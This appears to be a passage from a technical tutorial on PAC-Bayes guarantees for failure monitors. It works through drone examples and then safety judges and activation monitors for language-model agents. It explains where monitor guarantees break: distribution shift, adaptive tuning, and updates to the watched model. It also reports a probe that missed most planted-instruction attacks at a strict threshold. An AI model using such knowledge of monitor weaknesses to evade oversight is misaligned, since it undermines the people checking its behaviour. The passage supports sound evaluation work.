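This formula is loose. In the running example, with 10,000 cases and a training cost of 0.10, it gives 19.8% even for $B=0$, where the ordinary additive bound gives 12.7%. The inequality also holds for any multiple of the cost, and the formula simply fixes the multiple at 1. Choosing the best multiple leads to a second kl inverse, taken in the other argument:

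$$R'(Q)\;\le\;\sup\{b':\mathrm{kl}(b'\|b)\le B\},\qquad b=\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\big(\hat R(Q)\,|\,K\big).$$

Majumdar and colleagues calculate their final limits this way, as a small convex program. There is also a direct reason why it works. Recording only whether the predictor errs discards information about the environment, and discarding information cannot increase the divergence between two sources. For the running example, the limit grows with $B$ as follows:

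| $B$ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0819 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the new source | 11.7% | 13.2% | 16.5% | 26.5% | 72% |

Small shifts are expensive because the added amount grows roughly with the square root of $B$.

### The test with larger obstacles

Majumdar and colleagues tested the bound on their simulated ground vehicle, in the two worlds where all cylinders in an environment have the same radius. The training source favoured thin cylinders. The test source drew radii uniformly between 0.10 and 1.10 metres, so its average radius was 0.11 metres larger. The divergence between the two sources was 0.0819. The last row of the table gives the ordinary bounds for policies trained directly on the test source.

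| Training environments | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust bound, trained on the old source | 27.6% | 23.8% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Measured cost on the new source | 8.1% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary bound, trained on the new source | 17.0% | 13.8% | 11.0% | 9.6% |

The robust bound held every time, but it was more than twice the measured cost. More data would not have closed the gap, because the bound has to cover the worst source within the permitted divergence, and somewhat larger obstacles were a much milder change than that. If the policies' cost on the old source was about 5.5%, as Majumdar and colleagues measured for ordinary policies, the bound would stay near 17% even with unlimited training environments.

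With 500 environments from the new source, an engineer gets a limit of 17.0%, lower than the 18.5% she gets from 10,000 old environments and a known $B$. The experiment doesn't show whether training on the robust bound made the policies more robust, because the published results do not include ordinary policies trained on the old source and tested on the new one.

### Where $B$ comes from

Majumdar and colleagues knew $B$ because they had chosen both distributions of radii. An engineer who moves a drone to a new region has no such formula, and a sample of new flights cannot give her an upper limit on $B$ without further assumptions. Suppose one new flight in 1,000 meets an obstacle that the old source never produces. The KL divergence is then infinite, but 500 new flights will include no such obstacle about 61% of the time. (If nothing else has changed, this obstacle can raise the expected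 cost by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the divergence also greatly exaggerates the danger.)

Even when $B$ correctly bounds the overall divergence, the divergence among rare failures can be much larger. In the example with poles and wires, the overall divergence between the two regions is only 0.038, less than half the amount allowed for in the obstacle test, because nine out of ten flights are successful and unchanged. Among the failing flights alone, it is 0.38. Using that value in the robust bound raises the limit on missed failures from 27% to 69%.

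She can do better if she knows what has changed. Separate within-class bounds are 17% for pole crashes and 77% for wire crashes, and weighting them by each kind's share of crashes in the new region gives 53%. For this, she must know the new shares and assume that wire crashes are as hard to predict in the new region as in the old one. For wind, Gurgen and colleagues use a cost function that covers every disturbance up to a stated strength, but they still need the obstacle courses to come from the same source.

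### Warnings that change later episodes

A monitor can also change the source, because people act on its warnings. Suppose operators in the old region see many warnings near poles and redirect flights away from the poles. The pole crashes disappear, leaving only the 200 wire crashes, of which the monitor misses 120. Its missed-failure rate has risen from 20% to 60%, although the network is the same and the monitor misses fewer crashes than before.

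The most direct fix is to collect a fresh sample while the warnings are in use. This assumes the operators have finished adapting, since new routes would change the distribution of flights again. The engineer also has to re-run any flights that a warning cut short to find their labels, as Farid and colleagues did.

Alternatively, she can make the episode long enough to include the reaction. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, does something similar for language-model agents, which may attempt a task repeatedly. He treats ten attempts at one task as a single unit, so the error rate is per task. He warns that the result does not describe a system that stops at the first alarm, because that system would never make the later attempts. Such a system needs its own evaluation, with new runs for every candidate monitor.

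### Many rounds of tuning on one sample

The engineer can try any number of posteriors on one sample, but she cannot revise the prior, redefine a timely warning or drop awkward episodes after seeing the results. She can still choose among options at that point if she listed them in advance and divided the error budget $\delta$ among them. In the running example, a list of 1,000 priors raises the limit only from 11.7% to 12.1%.

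Engineers rarely tune from a list, because they use each result to choose what to try next. The budget then has to cover every prior that could have come up. If an engineer follows a fixed plan and learns only "better" or "worse" in each of 20 rounds, there are about a million possibilities, and the limit is 12.4%. If she instead reads a certificate with 10,000 possible values each time, there are $10^{80}$ possibilities, and the limit rises to 17.0%. She therefore gets a lower limit by looking at as little as possible between rounds. Without a fixed plan, she cannot count the possibilities and needs a fresh sample for the final certificate.

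In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) account in bits for their choice among $K$ configurations. Recording the choice takes $\log_2K$ bits, rounded up, and each bit adds 0.69 to the divergence.

Dividing a permitted false-alarm probability among several tests limits the total only if each test stays within its share. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes an alarm system for language models that tracks five statistics in two directions, making ten tests. Each test gets a tenth of the permitted probability, but false alarms on healthy held-out runs showed that the tests had exceeded their shares. In a synthetic check with 12 channels, thresholds that caused no false alarms on two calibration series caused a false alarm on 98.5% of new series.

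### Bounds that hold at every sample size

An engineer may also keep collecting episodes until the certificate looks good. The ordinary theorem assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so stopping this way can invalidate the certificate. Time-uniform PAC-Bayes bounds hold for all sample sizes simultaneously. *More PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024), the source of the theorem that Lamb and colleagues use, includes such bounds.

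The simplest version changes one step of Catoni's proof. Fix $\lambda>0$, let $C_i(f)$ be the cost of predictor $f$ in episode $i$, and let $R_i(f)$ be its expected cost in that episode given everything that happened before. Define

$$M_n(f)=\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n\big(R_i(f)-C_i(f)\big)-\frac{n\lambda^2}{8}\Big).$$

This quantity starts at 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, each new episode multiplies it by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1. Such a process is called a supermartingale, and averaging it over the prior preserves the property. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's to a whole sequence, says that the average ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The change of measure then gives, for every $n$ and every posterior at once,

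$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nR_i(Q)\;\le\;\hat R_n(Q)+\frac\lambda8+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

With the best $\lambda$ for 10,000 episodes, the limit in the running example is 12.2%, the same as with Catoni's ordinary bound, so the freedom to stop at any time doesn't raise the limit at that size. But with the same $\lambda$, the limit is 22% if she stops at 1,000 episodes, and it never falls below 11.1%. Using a list of several $\lambda$ values reduces this problem, as it does with Catoni's bound.

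The proof doesn't assume that episodes are independent, so earlier episodes and the monitor's warnings may influence later ones, as long as the engineer can still work out the loss every candidate would have had in each recorded episode. But the bound covers only the average expected loss over the episodes already run. If a monitor's error rate was 5% for the first 9,000 flights and 55% for the last 1,000, the average is 10%, far below the recent rate. To conclude anything about the next flight, the engineer still has to assume that the source of the episodes has stopped changing.

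Other bounds for dependent data assume that the dependence fades. *From PAC bounds on the generalization error to PAC bounds* (2026) gives a PAC-Bayes inequality whose gap shrinks like $\ln N/\sqrt N$, multiplied by constants that include how quickly the dependence fades. An engineer would have to know these constants. Even if they were zero, the formula would add 0.49 at 10,000 data points and 99% confidence, which is too large for a useful bound on an error rate. It is usually better to group related episodes, for example by obstacle course, and count each independent group as one case.

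### Monitors of language-model systems

Lamb and colleagues recently used these methods to certify "judges", classifiers that label a language model's response to a prompt as safe or unsafe. They started from five existing safety classifiers with up to 8 billion weights and adapted them to four benchmarks. As in the compression bounds for language models, a short description of the network gives a small divergence. Only the adaptation counts toward the description's length, because the original classifier was fixed before the sample was drawn.

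The LoRA-GT method makes that description extremely short. For a model with 32 layers, the smallest version stores one 2-bit number per layer and one 16-bit scale, a total of 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with 300,567 certification cases, the upper bounds on the five judges' overall error rates ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%, at 95% confidence. Ordinary LoRA, a standard way of adapting large models, had test errors 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower, but all its certificates were vacuous.

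A held-out test would probably serve the engineer better. If she set aside 10,000 of the BeaverTails cases, she could certify the more accurate LoRA judge with a margin of less than one percentage point. Lamb and colleagues aim mainly at small samples, such as the 792 cases of their smallest benchmark. But at that size, an 80-bit adaptation with a training error of 10% gets an upper bound of about 27% on its error rate, while a judge trained on half of the cases and wrong on 10% of the rest would get a bound of 13%.

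In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitor text while a model writes it. A second model scores each step, and the monitor warns when a score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold on labelled sequences to limit false alarms, either on average or with high probability, much like the two conformal rules for the drone. On mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, both versions kept false alarms within the target over ten runs. A rival method based on a time-uniform test exceeded its targets of 5% and 10% for one of the models, possibly because it must estimate probability densities from the calibration data.

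The share of failures that Schirmer and colleagues' monitors caught depended on the scoring model. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset using a model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in another using a general-purpose safety classifier.

Gao's results show that the guarantee can fail in practice. He tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations to predict whether an agent will follow instructions planted in a tool's output. He used 100 safe calibration cases to set a threshold that should have kept the false alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On 75 safe test cases, the monitor raised 14 false alarms, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same source, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The code, agent and threshold were unchanged, but the two sets contained different user tasks.

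At the stricter 5% target, the same monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 2 of 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. On another benchmark, Gao set no threshold because he had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. At 95% confidence, limiting the false alarm rate to 5% requires 59 such cases, and limiting it to 10% requires 29.

### After an update of the watched model

For a judge, the source includes the model that writes the responses. Lamb and colleagues state that changing this model, its sampling settings, its system prompt or the mix of user prompts creates a new distribution, which the old certificate does not cover. An updated model may fail less often but in ways that were absent from the monitor's training sample, as with the poles and wires. Retraining can also change what the model's activations represent, which is a further problem for a monitor that reads them.

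The robust bound is little help because small changes add up over a long text. If an update shifts the probabilities of each next token by a divergence of 0.001, the divergence over a 1,000-token record is 1, and the running example's limit rises from 11.7% to 72%.

A new labelled sample is far more informative, and the engineer can keep the old monitor while she collects it. The old posterior does not depend on the new sample, so it can serve as the prior for further training. If she leaves the monitor unchanged, she only needs a held-out test. If the unchanged monitor makes 100 errors in 1,000 new episodes, the upper bound on its error rate is about 12.5% at 99% confidence. Bounding its missed-failure rate takes longer, because she has to wait for the updated model to fail often enough.
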